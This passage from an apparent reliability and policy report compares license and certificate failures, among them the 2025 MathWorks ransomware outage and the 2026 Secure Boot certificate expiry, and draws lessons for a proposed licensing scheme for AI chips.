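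| June 3, 2:04 p.m. | Most of the online store and more of the License Center | 15.8 |
| June 5, 5:28 p.m. | The whole License Center | 17.9 |

The License Center is the website where customers activate licenses and administrators manage them. Starting May 28, people could activate a license or link their account to one, but they still could not buy products or renew maintenance contracts.

Universities gave different dates for the end of the outage. Western Washington University's *MATLAB and other MathWorks Product Access Outage* (2025) reported service restored on May 27, when the download service was still down. JAIST's *[Restored] Problems in MathWorks (MATLAB)* (2025), from a Japanese research university, gives June 6, which matches the last entry in the table after allowing for the time difference.

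According to MathWorks' later statement, *May 2025 Ransomware Incident* (2025), the intruders' last observed activity was on May 18, the first of the 18 days. Nearly all of that time therefore went on investigation and repair. A server that attackers merely flood with traffic can usually return to work soon after the flood stops, but a company has to check and restore systems that intruders have entered.

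### Who could keep working

The effect on each user depended mostly on when MATLAB next needed something from MathWorks:

| How the person used MATLAB | What it needed from MathWorks | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| MATLAB Online, in a browser | Servers to run on | No access until May 23 |
| A license that requires a login at every start | The sign-in service | No access until about May 21 |
| A copy already activated on the computer | Nothing until the license expired | Kept working |
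| A computer served by a local license server | Nothing until the server's license file expired | Kept working |
| A new installation, activation or renewal | Downloads, an account or the License Center | Blocked until May 28 or later |

MathWorks' Login Named User license requires a login at every start, and the company recommends it for rented cloud computers. MathWorks' *Can MATLAB and its toolboxes be run on an offline computer?* (2017), updated six months before the attack, explains that MATLAB must check the user's account with the company's servers and won't start without an internet connection. MathWorks' *What is Login Named User and how can I use it?* (2025) adds that the connection must be uninterrupted. This license has no renewal margin, so a failure of the sign-in service affects users the next time they start the program.

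Ordinary Individual licenses and Designated Computer licenses need no network once MATLAB is installed. The campus version of the Individual license makes each person sign in the first time they run MATLAB on a particular computer, after which they can work offline, according to MathWorks' *Quick Start Guide for MATLAB Campus-Wide License*. MathWorks' slides for administrators, *Campus-Wide License Management* (2024), add that offline use requires an unexpired license. Consistent with these documents, National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan told users in its *MATLAB Website Service Interruption Notice* that they could not download or activate MATLAB but that installed copies were unaffected.

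By contrast, SciVision's blog post *Mathworks / Matlab ransomware May 2025* (2025) says the outage affected people's ability to start MATLAB worldwide. That was true of some users. Pitt IT's *Vendor Issue Affecting MATLAB Software* (2025), a University of Pittsburgh log, reports that people could not sign in to MATLAB until May 21 and lists computer labs and a virtual lab among the affected services. Labs may have had more trouble than personal laptops because each person has to sign in the first time they use MATLAB on each computer. Under such a license, a student could have kept using MATLAB on a lab computer where they had already signed in, but not on a new one.

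A few complaints remain unexplained. On May 29, Prasad (2025), in *Cannot acquire a MATLAB license*, reported a warning that MATLAB would try nine more times to get a license and then close. Another user blamed the attack, but nobody confirmed this, and sign-in had been working for eight days. Installed copies can also have their own faults. In an earlier forum thread, *Matlab asks me to sign in when I'm offline*, a user's installed copy required a sign-in whenever the computer was offline. MathWorks fixed this, but the computer had to go online to receive the fix.

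### One license file for a whole campus

Some universities and companies run a license manager, a program on a server in their own network. An administrator installs a license file from MathWorks on it. When somebody starts MATLAB, the computer requests a key from the license manager over the local network. MathWorks' servers are not involved until the file needs replacing.

During the outage, RRZE (2025), the computing center of the university in Erlangen, Germany, told staff that they could use MATLAB on their work computers through the center's license server, without a MathWorks account and without sending data to the company. Students could do the same in computer rooms that had the software. TU Dortmund's *MathWorks, the manufacturer of MATLAB, has been hit by a ransomware attack* gave its employees similar advice. Both universities also told people to avoid MathWorks' online services.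 Their staff could therefore keep working without contacting the issuer.

SC Media's *MathWorks confirms ransomware attack amid ongoing outages* reports that the attack spared some customers who did not depend on MathWorks' licensing server. CybersecAsia's *Ransonware attack cripples computational software at the worst possible time* (2025) reports that the outage affected educational institutions worldwide during exams and prompted workarounds.

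According to MathWorks' *Borrow Licenses*, customers with certain commercial licenses can check out a license to a laptop and then disconnect from the local server for up to 30 days, which is longer than the outage lasted. Campus licenses don't allow this.

MathWorks had been moving universities away from local license servers. According to *MathWorks Licensing for HPC Centers and Community Portals*, a forum thread, the company had begun asking them to replace the shared licenses in teaching labs with licenses tied to named people, starting with a version released in 2023. MathWorks' *Campus-Wide License* says this ensures that everyone can use its online products as well as the desktop program. It also means that a student using a lab computer for the first time can run the program only if MathWorks' sign-in service is working. Universities that had finished the change by May 2025 were therefore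 more exposed to the outage than those that had delayed it.

MathWorks can safely let a campus hold a license file that lasts for months, because the worst likely result of misuse is some lost revenue. Petrie's proposed limit on hoarding would restrict this kind of reserve.

### Annual licenses and shared expiry dates

Campus licenses typically need renewing once a year. If their expiry dates were spread evenly over the year, about 3% would have expired during the ten days without activation. A chip with a single week-long license and no spares would have stopped before activation returned.

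Most of that 3% could have avoided trouble. According to King Saud University's *Campus Wide License installation* (2023), MATLAB warns users starting 15 days before their license expires. Anyone whose license expired during those ten days should have been warned before the attack began, and could have renewed then. People who ignored the warning had no easy way to renew. MathWorks describes two ways to update an expired license, an activation program and a file from its website, and both normally rely on the company's servers. None of its status updates offered a temporary extension.

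But expiry dates are not spread evenly through the year. In 2023, the University of Waterloo in Canada asked people with installed copies of MATLAB to update their license file by September 30 (*MATLAB renewal September 30 2023*, 2023). People whose computers got their licenses from a server did not have to do anything. An outage in the last ten days of that September would have affected everyone who had left the update late, while the same outage in May would have affected none of them.

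An attacker can choose when to take a server down, whereas accidental failures happen on random dates. Waterloo published its deadline on its website, where an attacker could have read it. Nothing public suggests that the MathWorks attackers chose their date with license renewals in mind.

### A valid license was not always enough

To run MATLAB on a new laptop, a student needed a MathWorks account and then had to sign in, download the software, and activate it, all through MathWorks services. Existing users could generally sign in again from May 21, but they could not set up MATLAB on a new computer until downloads and activation returned a week later. Students without an account had to wait until about May 29. MathWorks also warned that some people who had not signed in since October 11, 2024 would be unable to sign in, but did not explain why that date mattered.

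On May 27, a customer with an existing account tried to download a license file and got only the message "no healthy upstream." Switching machines and networks did not help (forum thread, *"No Healthy Upstream" when trying to get to Mathworks Licensing Manager*, 2025). In *Unable to Install Parallel Computing Toolbox Despite Having License Access* (2025), another customer had confirmed a license for an add-on but could not install it. JAIST and NTHU sent people who could not install MATLAB to a cloud desktop and to campus labs, where working copies already existed.

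*Some Thoughts on the Prolonged MATLAB Outage* (2025) describes users whose copies of MATLAB still worked but who could not open the online help or install extra packages. One package came as a small file that downloaded the rest from MathWorks' servers, so saving the file in advance would not have helped. Dan Dolan usually keeps the help pages on his own computer in case he has no internet connection at a critical moment, and he found them useful during the outage.

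An issuer of chip licenses would need similar supporting services. In Petrie's design, owners might get their licenses through a web portal. If the portal or its account system failed, owners could not collect new licenses, even if the regulator could still sign them.

### When customers stopped trusting the software

Some people lost the use of MATLAB even though their licenses were probably fine. UPEI's *Security Notice* (2025) advised all staff and students at the University of Prince Edward Island in Canada to stop using every MathWorks product until the university could confirm that the products were safe. A local license server would not have helped them. Dortmund and Erlangen warned only against using the online services.

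Fowles (2025) announced in *Vendor incident at MathWorks* that UMass Lowell would reset the university passwords of people who had used MathWorks systems, because there were signs that the attack might have involved the company's sign-in system. University of Waterloo's *MathWorks (MATLAB) Account Passwords and New Account Degradation* (2025) asked users to change their passwords. Professor Tim Lueth wrote in the forum thread about the outage that he feared attackers would replace MATLAB's installer with one that spread ransomware to its users.

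MathWorks eventually reported that its completed investigation had found no reason for customers to block its software. With hindsight, Prince Edward Island could have let people keep using their installed copies, but it did not know that in May.

On August 22, MathWorks wrote to people whose personal information the intruders might have seen. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2025) states that the unauthorized access appears to have begun around April 17, a month before the company discovered it. The information varied by person and may have included names, addresses, dates of birth, and Social Security or other national identification numbers. MathWorks had seen no sign that anyone had sold, published or misused it. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2025) lists 10,476 affected people.

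A month of undetected access would be more serious at an issuer of chip licenses, because intruders might use the time to copy the signing key. They could then make valid licenses for smuggled chips. The issuer would have to change the key, which would cut off honest owners whose firmware was out of date. MathWorks has not reported the theft of a signing key.

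## Secure Boot, 2026: certificates that expire without stopping the machine

Three Microsoft certificates expired in June and October 2026. Secure Boot uses them to check what software may run when a Windows computer starts. Computers without the replacements kept starting, because Secure Boot ignores the certificates' expiry dates. Microsoft had put the same certificates on Windows computers since Windows 8, so a fail-closed expiry check could have caused a far larger common-cause failure than SoftBank's.

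### What Secure Boot checks

When a PC starts, its firmware runs first and loads a program called a boot loader, which then loads Windows. Malware that replaces the boot loader is hard to detect because it starts before any antivirus program. With Secure Boot on, the firmware runs the boot loader only if its signature can be verified with a trusted certificate.

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes how the firmware stores this trust. An allowed list contains the certificates whose signatures the firmware accepts. A forbidden list overrides it and blocks particular programs or certificates. The firmware also stores the certificates of those who may change the two lists, usually Microsoft and the computer's manufacturer. The three expiring certificates had different jobs:

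| Certificate | Expiry in 2026 | What Microsoft signed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | June 24 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | June 27 | Other companies' boot software, including Linux boot loaders |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | October 19 | The Windows boot loader |

### Why a computer without the new certificates still starts

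An old computer's boot loader has a signature that Microsoft made years ago and that still matches. According to the security company ESET, the certificate's expiry date does not affect the firmware's check. A program with a valid signature stays trusted as long as the certificate is on the allowed list and neither the program nor the certificate is on the forbidden list.

Firmware ignores the expiry date because it has no reliable source for the current date. *Why?* (kraxel, 2025), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, explains that the only clock available during boot is one people can easily change. The certificate format requires an expiry date, so firmware turns off the time check. Enforcing the date would do little against an attacker, who could set the clock back as VMware's customers did, but it could stop an honest owner whose clock was wrong.

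In July 2025, LWN warned that Linux installation disks would stop booting once Microsoft's key expired, unless they had a newly signed boot loader. The Linux developer Matthew Garrett disputed the article's account of the expiry in *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you*. A reader, linuxtardis (2025), gave evidence for Garrett's side in *September expiration date*, pointing out that Ubuntu 22.04, a widely used version of Linux, was shipping a boot loader whose signing certificate had expired nine months earlier.

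The 2026 expiry dates were a bigger test. On July 14, three weeks after the first expiry, Microsoft wrote in a release note that computers without the new certificates would continue to start (quoted in Windows Latest's *Microsoft*, 2026). After the October date, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) and Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* gave the same account. Both may have repeated Microsoft's assurance without testing it, but a worldwide failure of PCs to start would have been hard to miss.

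### What an unrenewed computer loses

A computer without the new certificates also continues to receive ordinary Windows updates. But according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), it stops receiving new versions of the Windows boot loader, changes to the allowed and forbidden lists, and fixes for newly discovered flaws in the start-up process. It therefore becomes less secure over time.

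In Windows Latest's *Microsoft answers what you must do* (2026), Scott Shell, who works on Secure Boot's design at Microsoft, explains that updates Microsoft signed before June 24 will work indefinitely, but that the company can't use the old key to sign additions to the forbidden list after that date. A computer that trusts only the old key may therefore miss those additions.

This limit seems to come from Microsoft's signing rules. A user on Microsoft Tech Community argues that firmware would accept a new update even if Microsoft signed it with the expired certificate, and guesses that policy or the signing system prevents Microsoft from doing so. If the user is right, the expiry date restricts what Microsoft signs and has no direct effect on what the computer accepts.

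The same comment describes a check that needs no clock, because the firmware only compares two timestamps. It replaces one of its lists only if the update has a later timestamp than the last one it accepted. A chip in Petrie's design similarly rejects any license numbered lower than one it has already used.

### Signatures that outlast their certificates

Programs that run after Windows has started often stay valid for a different reason. When a developer signs a program, a separate timestamping service can certify that the signature existed at that time. Computers later check whether the certificate was valid then, so a program signed and timestamped in 2020 can still pass in 2026 even if its certificate expired in 2021. A thief who steals the key after the certificate expires can't get an honest service to backdate a new signature. Such timestamps could have given Firefox the evidence it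 needed to keep accepting old add-ons in 2019.

SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, similarly says that Secure Boot signatures remain valid if Microsoft made them before the certificate expired. That is true of old boot loaders, but the firmware does not check the signing date.

### Replacing the certificates, and the faults it caused

Microsoft began replacing the certificates in 2024, mostly through monthly Windows updates. Some computers also needed new firmware from their manufacturer. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026), Nuno Costa, who runs Windows servicing at Microsoft, called the work one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across Windows.

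Microsoft grouped computers by model and by firmware version and date, and installed the certificates automatically where its data showed this was safe. Its *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* lists reasons the update might not arrive, including faulty firmware and company firewalls that block the diagnostic data. Firefox's first repair in 2019 similarly missed people who did not share usage data.

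Windows shows the result as a green, yellow or red badge in its security settings. According to Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026), an administrator can dismiss even a red warning by choosing "I accept the risks, don't remind me." SoftBank wanted a similar warning from its switches instead of a restart. The badges are off by default on company-managed computers and servers, where Microsoft assumes administrators track the certificates centrally.

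Replacing the certificates caused more trouble than their expiry. An HP firmware update in April 2026 introduced a fault that could interfere with BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk and requires a recovery key if the start-up process appears to have changed. Affected computers required the key at every restart until the certificate change was complete. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) reports that one administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops still had the problem in July with the latest firmware. It also reports that Ed Tittel, one of the site's writers, gave up on a desktop computer's firmware and replaced its motherboard.

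Microsoft responded by pausing the update on computers with known problems until their manufacturers could supply better firmware (Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026)). It could wait because those computers worked without the new certificates, an option Azure's engineers did not have during the leap-day outage of 2012.

Many computers still lacked the new certificates when the June expiry date passed, though no public count is known. Microsoft has set no cutoff for updating them. It told administrators on July 15 that a computer left on a shelf for months would get the certificates after it reconnected to Windows Update, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026).

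A computer can still fail to start if its firmware lacks a certificate that its boot loader needs. Shell gave the example of a PC with Secure Boot turned off. Windows can install a boot loader that Microsoft signed with the 2023 certificate, but it can't add that certificate to the firmware while Secure Boot is off. If the owner then turns Secure Boot on, the firmware rejects the boot loader, and someone has to repair the machine by hand.

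Linux could have the same problem later. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* describes a boot loader that works on both old and new computers because it is signed under both the old and new certificates. But according to the Debian Wiki, boot loaders submitted for signing after June 2026 can have only the new signature, so a computer without the new certificate won't start them.

### Old software that stays trusted

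Because Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, flawed old software stays trusted until somebody finds and blocks it. ESET found 11 old Linux boot loaders, all signed by Microsoft, that an attacker could use to get around Secure Boot. The attacker could copy one of them onto any computer that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' software, even if the computer didn't have Linux. ESET reported them on February 16, 2026, and Microsoft added them to the forbidden list on June 9, nearly four months later. The certificate's expiry on June 27 would not have blocked them.

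More boot loaders of this type may exist. According to HotHardware's *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years*, nobody centrally tracked them before 2017, and Microsoft can't block one until someone identifies it. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told TechSpot that the findings were "a solid rebuke of the entire secure boot model."

Space for the forbidden list is also limited. ESET cites an estimate that PCs typically have 32 kilobytes for it, and the response to a single incident in 2020 used 10 of them. Newer boot loaders can save space by enforcing a minimum version number instead of listing every banned file, but the oldest ones predate that system and don't enforce the minimum.

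A computer whose certificates haven't been renewed is exposed because it still trusts the old software and may not receive new additions to the forbidden list. Microsoft blocked the 11 boot loaders ESET reported 15 days before Microsoft's old key for changing the list expired. If ESET had reported them a month later and Microsoft had taken as long to respond, computers without the new key might never have received the block.

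Microsoft could end trust in all the old Windows boot loaders by putting their 2011 certificate on the forbidden list, and ESET expects it to do so soon. Any computer still dependent on one of them would then fail to start. Some owners have not waited for Microsoft. On November 2, two weeks after that certificate expired, Tittel (2026), in *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate*, described revoking a 2011 certificate on one of his own machines.

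### How far this helps a chip license

NetEye Blog (2026) describes Secure Boot as "a chain of trust, not a subscription license check." An operating license for an AI chip is much closer to a subscription, and it has to fail closed to stop a smuggler. A PC whose certificates aren't renewed loses security updates, which would hardly deter someone who only wanted the computing power.

But a licensing system would also contain certificates whose expiry need not stop anything. One might protect a link that monitors the chip's temperature, and its expiry could trigger a warning while the chip kept working. Another might identify the website where owners collect licenses. Its expiry could also be treated leniently, because the chip checks the signature on each license however the file arrives. Someone impersonating the website could withhold licenses or collect information about customers, but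 could not forge a license.

Designers would have to choose this leniency. Microsoft has not done so for the certificates that Windows uses to recognize its update servers, which expire on May 17 and June 19, 2027. A computer without the replacements will lose access to Windows Update, according to Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026). Mynavi News' *Windows Updateの証明書が2027年に期限切れ、影響を受けるOSと対処方法* (2026) explains that people with supported versions of Windows can still download the necessary update from a separate Microsoft website and install it by hand. Email would be a similar fallback in Petrie's design.

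The issuer's signing key is a harder case. After a routine key change, the issuer could keep signing with the old key for chips with outdated firmware. But if someone stole the old key, the issuer would need every chip to reject it. A PC owner has good reason to install an update that blocks a stolen key, but a smuggler using licenses made with that key would refuse the update.

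## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates and Ericsson's certificate all had fixed expiry dates. Computers kept starting after Microsoft's expired in 2026, but two national phone networks failed when Ericsson's expired in 2018, so the damage must have depended on something besides the expiry. The table lists the cases together, but its outage times are only roughly comparable, because SoftBank's runs until its whole network was back, while Firefox's is for most users.

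| Case | What lapsed or failed | What it protected | What the system did | Everyone hit at once? | Time to diagnose | Time to restore | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, 2018 | Hard-coded certificate expired | Link to an internal health monitor | Switches restarted; 4G failed | Yes | 2 h 15 min, to the switch software | 4 h 25 min | Older software version |
| O2, 2018 | The same certificate | The same link | 2G, 3G and 4G data failed | Yes | About 12 h, to a working fix | 22 h 42 min | Not published |
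| Azure, 2012 | New certificates could not be created | Secrets sent to virtual machines | New virtual machines failed; recovery software spread the fault | No, it spread as virtual machines were created | 2 h 38 min | 13 h 23 min for most clusters; 34 h 15 min for everything | Corrected software, after a second outage in seven clusters |
| Azure Storage, 2013 | Three certificates expired | Encrypted connections to customers' data | HTTPS failed; HTTP still worked | Yes, within 3 min | At most 46 min | About 10 h 15 min for most customers | New certificates put directly on servers |
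| Firefox, 2019 | Intermediate certificate expired | Users, from malicious add-ons | Disabled add-ons | No, over about a day | Not published | About 15 to 21 h for most users; 20 days to the last fix | Replacement certificate sent to browsers |
| Chromecast, 2025 | Intermediate certificate expired | Proof that a device was genuine | Google's apps refused the device | Apparently, for two models | About 2 days | 4 to 8 days; up to 11 after a factory reset | New firmware, then a new app |
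| VMware, 2008 | Time limit left in finished software | VMware, from continued use of test versions | Refused to start or move virtual machines | No, by time zone and then at each start | About 2 h at one customer | 21 to 38 h to a patch | Clocks set back, then a patch |
| Windows, 2007 | Servers gave wrong answers | Microsoft's sales | Removed some features | No, only computers that checked in | Not published | Nearly 20 h, then a step by each owner | Servers corrected; owners validated again |
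| Windows, 2018 | Servers gave wrong answers | Microsoft's sales | Showed a warning; some copies reportedly became Home | Not published | Not published | 1 to 2 days | Automatic reactivation |
| MathWorks, 2025 | Attack took license services down | MathWorks' sales | Blocked activations and some sign-ins | No, when each user next needed the servers | Not published | 10 days for activation; 18 for everything | MathWorks restored its systems |
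| Secure Boot, 2026 | Three certificates expired | The start-up process | Computers kept starting | No outage | None needed | None needed | Not applicable |

### Expiry alone did not set the damage

Nothing expired in four of the eleven rows, including the one with the longest outage, at MathWorks. In the Secure Boot row, three certificates expired, but no computer is known to have stopped working as a result.

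O2 and SoftBank come closest to a fair test, because the same certificate expired in both networks at the same moment. O2's outage lasted five times as long as SoftBank's. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reports that Telstra, an Australian operator that also worked closely with Ericsson, was not affected. Telstra gave no reason, but Ericsson had said that the problem affected only customers running one of two software versions, so Telstra probably ran another version.

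A faster diagnosis did not always lead to a faster repair. SoftBank took longer to suspect the right machines than Azure's engineers took to find the expired storage certificates, but it restored service in less than half the time Azure needed.

### A shared expiry date

This factor is clearest at O2, SoftBank and Azure Storage. Microsoft called its three storage certificates "a single point of failure."

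Firefox, the Chromecast and VMware also had shared expiry dates, but other features spread the failures out or confined them. Firefox checked add-ons at a different hour for each user. VMware's hosts followed local time and checked only when someone started or moved a virtual machine. The Chromecast's date covered one generation of hardware, and 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025) reported that the third-generation model and the Ultra seemed to be working normally.

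In Azure's leap-day outage, the two Windows faults and the MathWorks attack, the affected machines shared either a faulty date calculation or one company's servers, not an expiry date. Secure Boot had shared expiry dates but no outage. A shared date therefore limits how many machines can fail together, but does not by itself make them fail.

### An action out of proportion to what the check protected

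At O2 and SoftBank, the expired certificate protected a monitoring link, but its expiry led to restarts of the switches that connected phones nationwide. On leap day, Azure's software treated one new virtual machine's failure to respond as proof of broken hardware and moved working virtual machines off the server. VMware's time limit was meant to retire test versions of its software, but it stopped customers from starting virtual machines on the released version.

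Firefox and the Chromecast are less clear cases. It is reasonable to refuse malicious add-ons and counterfeit devices, but an expired certificate was not evidence of either. According to 9to5Google, the refused Chromecasts still showed their screensaver, with the time and weather.

Azure Storage is a borderline case. Refusing an encrypted connection because its certificate has expired is normal and usually right. But plain HTTP still worked, so customers who needed their data immediately had to fetch it unencrypted. That was worse for their privacy than an encrypted connection whose certificate had expired a few minutes earlier.

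Disproportionate action is mostly absent from the Windows faults, which left computers usable. It is also absent from most of the MathWorks case, because a license exists to stop unlicensed copies from running, although requiring a login at every start is arguably excessive. Secure Boot ignores the expiry date, so expiry triggered no action.

### An expiry the operator could not see

SoftBank, O2 and VMware's customers could not see the expiry dates that affected them, and Chromecast owners had no practical way to know theirs. VMware had forgotten its date. Google could have checked, since the expired certificate belonged to its own device-authentication authority, according to PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week’s outage?* (2025). Whether anyone at Google was tracking the date is not public.

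The expiry dates for Azure Storage, Firefox and Secure Boot were known well in advance, but Azure Storage and Firefox still had outages. Azure's storage team acted on its reminders but didn't get the new certificates onto the servers in time. Mozilla's signing team believed that browsers ignored the expiry date. In the remaining cases, there was no expiry date to see.

So making a date visible is not enough. Saint-Andre and Miller concluded that no individual or team was to blame for the Firefox outage, and that the relevant teams had not understood how their systems fitted together. Among other things, they recommended keeping some test machines with their clocks set to future dates. Unlike a calendar of expiry dates, such a machine can expose a date that nobody knows about, as at SoftBank, or one that everybody knows about but has misunderstood, as at Mozilla.

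Hidden expiry dates may also slow diagnosis, though the evidence is thin. Azure's engineers, who had their own records of the storage certificates, diagnosed the problem in less than an hour, while SoftBank took more than two hours to trace its trouble to the switch software. VMware's log files showed clearly that the product had expired, but Kilham wrote that his team still took "a couple of hours" to confirm the problem and find a way around it.

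### A repair that depended on the failed part

VMware's customers faced this problem most directly, because the fault prevented them from moving virtual machines to another host, which they normally had to do before installing the patch.

Azure's automatic recovery had a similar flaw on leap day, because every virtual machine it recreated needed the kind of certificate the software couldn't create. Microsoft later said it was working out which services others depended on, so that it could recover those first. At MathWorks, anyone whose license ran out during the attack normally had to renew it through the servers that were down.

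The Chromecast outage allows an unusually clean comparison because all the owners had the same fault and the same vendor. Only those who had reset their device depended on the app that was rejecting it. They waited up to 11 days for a fix, while most of the others had one within eight. Mozilla avoided a similar dependency by signing its first fix under the new certificate.

Azure Storage does not quite fit the pattern of a repair that depends on the failed part, because the Fabric Controller obstructed the repair but was working normally. SoftBank had no such dependency, because its older software was on a separate server and contained no certificate. In both Windows faults, the computers stayed online and could reach the repaired servers. Secure Boot has needed no emergency repair. Nothing public shows whether O2's repair depended on the failed part. This is a serious gap, because such a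 dependency might explain why O2 took so much longer than SoftBank.

### Accidental stops and deliberate refusals

Every check in the table was designed to refuse something, but the cases differ in whether anybody had decided that the product should stop working when the check failed. Ericsson probably didn't intend a phone network to stop on December 6, 2018, but MathWorks does intend MATLAB not to start without a valid license. MathWorks's mistake, if it made one, was to make licensed customers depend on servers that an attacker could take down.

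The Ericsson, Azure, Firefox and Chromecast cases were accidental in this sense. They are good evidence of how an ordinary certificate deep inside a larger system can stop that system, and of how long an emergency repair takes. A licensing scheme would have such certificates in its own servers and software. But these cases can't show how often a license check would refuse a paying customer, because none of the checks was designed to distinguish paying customers from anyone else.

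Microsoft's Windows validation service failed in 2007 by giving wrong answers, while MathWorks's license service failed by giving none. Reporters sometimes confused the two problems. eWeek's *Vista Validation Woes Caused* described Microsoft's service as down for about 20 hours, but if it had been down, Windows would have accepted every copy as genuine and customers would have lost nothing. Both companies had also built in a good deal of leniency, so the same faults would probably have done more harm under a stricter check.

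The VMware outage belongs partly to each group. Its programmers deliberately wrote the refusal into the code, but nobody meant it to be in the finished product. The outage is useful evidence of what a strict check does to entitled customers, but weaker evidence of how often a working license system would wrongly refuse them, because the cause was leftover test code.

The remedies differ too. SoftBank could ask for a warning instead of a restart without losing anything it wanted, but a license check that only gave a warning would no longer enforce the license.

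### Why identical backups fail together

SoftBank's common-cause failure stopped every Ericsson packet switch at its centers in Tokyo and Osaka, according to SoftBank (2018). A simple way to estimate the effect of shared faults, which reliability engineers call the beta-factor model, is to assume that a fraction β of each machine's failures also stop its backups and that the rest happen independently. If each machine has a chance p of failing on a given day, the chance that all n machines fail on the same day is roughly

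βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

Suppose p is one in a thousand. With no shared faults, two machines would fail together about once in 2,700 years. If one failure in ten is shared, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about once in 27 years. A third identical machine hardly changes this, because it reduces only the second term, which is already tiny.

The model's inputs are invented, and it understates the harm from an expiry date because failures in it are random. An expired certificate that stops one switch also stops every other switch that uses it, on a day fixed in advance.

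Running different software can protect a system when physical separation does not. Azure's storage clusters avoided the leap-day outage because they did not run the faulty guest agent, according to Microsoft. But different systems can share a weakness. Microsoft ran its public status page on two separate infrastructures in case one failed, yet the page was intermittently unavailable during the outage, partly because so many customers were trying to read it.

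### When an older version, another vendor or a local store helps

An older version helps if it predates the fault and the operator has a complete, working copy. SoftBank met both conditions. So did a VMware customer in Kilham's thread who had been trying out Update 2 on some servers, put them back to Update 1 and reported that all was well. But VMware also had reports of the same fault on Update 1 hosts that had installed a particular patch. On leap day an older version would not have helped Azure, because both the old and the new guest agent contained the bug. Azure's engineers combined old and new parts in seven clusters, which caused a second outage.

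Software from another vendor is less likely to contain the same mistake. Some other companies' apps, for example, should still have worked with the rejected Chromecasts. After its outage, SoftBank bought switches from a second supplier for this reason, but those switches are not known to have faced a comparable failure. Most customers use one vendor because it is less work. In the VMware thread, a customer called dj1 described this as a trade-off between efficiency and the risk of having every service "in the same basket." A second vendor gives little protection if both products need approval from the same issuer.

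A local store of licenses keeps systems running while the issuer is unavailable, as the campus license servers did during the MathWorks attack. The store has to be set up before the outage, and it can't help if the license check itself is faulty, as VMware's was.

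## How often expiry causes outages

Expired certificates caused well-known outages at O2, SoftBank and Azure Storage. These outages show that one expired file can stop a national phone network, but an operator can't use them to estimate how likely its next renewal is to fail, because companies don't write post-mortems of renewals that worked. An estimate requires the number of renewals attempted as well as the number that failed.

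Azure renewed hundreds of certificates a month, which allows a rough estimate of how often renewals fail. If it renewed 300 a month, the 2013 storage outage was one failure in about 3,600 renewals over a year. This estimate is biased upward because it uses a year selected for having an outage.

Unreported failures, however, bias the estimate downward. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of public outage records, found that Amazon's cloud service gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. Expired certificates could have caused some of the others without anyone outside Amazon knowing.

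### Late renewals on the public web

Web certificates provide the best denominator for estimating how often expiry causes outages. The largest issuer is Let's Encrypt, a free service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). According to ISRG's *10 years* (2025), Let's Encrypt was often issuing ten million certificates a day by late 2025. At that rate, it would issue about 3.65 billion a year. If the press reported 100 outages from expired web certificates in a year, that would be one for every 36 million certificates issued.

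That ratio would make renewal look far more reliable than it is, because most lapses never reach the press. CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?* counts lapses using the public logs in which issuers record web certificates. For 316.6 million certificates that expired in May 2026, it searched for a later certificate covering the same web addresses. It found that 3.9 million, or 1.2%, were replaced up to five days after expiry, and another 1.7% in the last three days before expiry. Most often, the replacement came about a month before expiry.

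Owners were late renewing 6.0% of certificates valid for about a year, but only 0.4% of those valid for 90 to 100 days. CertObserver suggests that owners of short-lived certificates are more likely to have automated renewal.

These figures are based on when issuers made certificates, not when owners installed them, so Azure's storage certificates of 2013 would have counted as renewed on time. A late replacement, however, might belong to a site nobody visits. No matching replacement appeared within the five days for 27.7% of the certificates. Many of their owners may have changed the certificate's list of addresses, while others may have closed the site or renewed the certificate weeks late.

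*Measurement and Analysis of Automated Certificate Reissuance*, an older, peer-reviewed study by Omolola, Roberts and colleagues, found more late renewals. It examined 1.03 billion certificates that Let's Encrypt had issued by May 2020, grouped by the addresses they covered. In roughly 10% of the groups, the typical gap between certificates was longer than the 90 days a certificate lasts, so those owners usually renewed after expiry. This doesn't contradict the 0.4%, because a neglected hobby site that renews a month late every time counts as one group in the older study, but CertObserver's five-day window misses it.

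Neither study covers private certificates, which don't appear in the public logs but were behind most of the outages in the comparison table. Ericsson, Mozilla and Google had each used them, and Azure Storage's was the only expired certificate in the table that belonged to the public web. Licenses for AI chips would presumably be private too, so web figures are at best a loose guide to how often the licenses would lapse.

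### Cloud and telecom statistics

Other studies start with serious incidents and measure what share certificates caused. The largest, *AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues), reviewed reports on 2,051 high-impact incidents in 468 Azure services since 2020. It recorded every contributing factor, an average of 3.6 per incident. Faults in authentication or authorization (checking who someone is and what they may do) contributed to 7% of incidents, or about 144, which took an average of 21 hours to mitigate.

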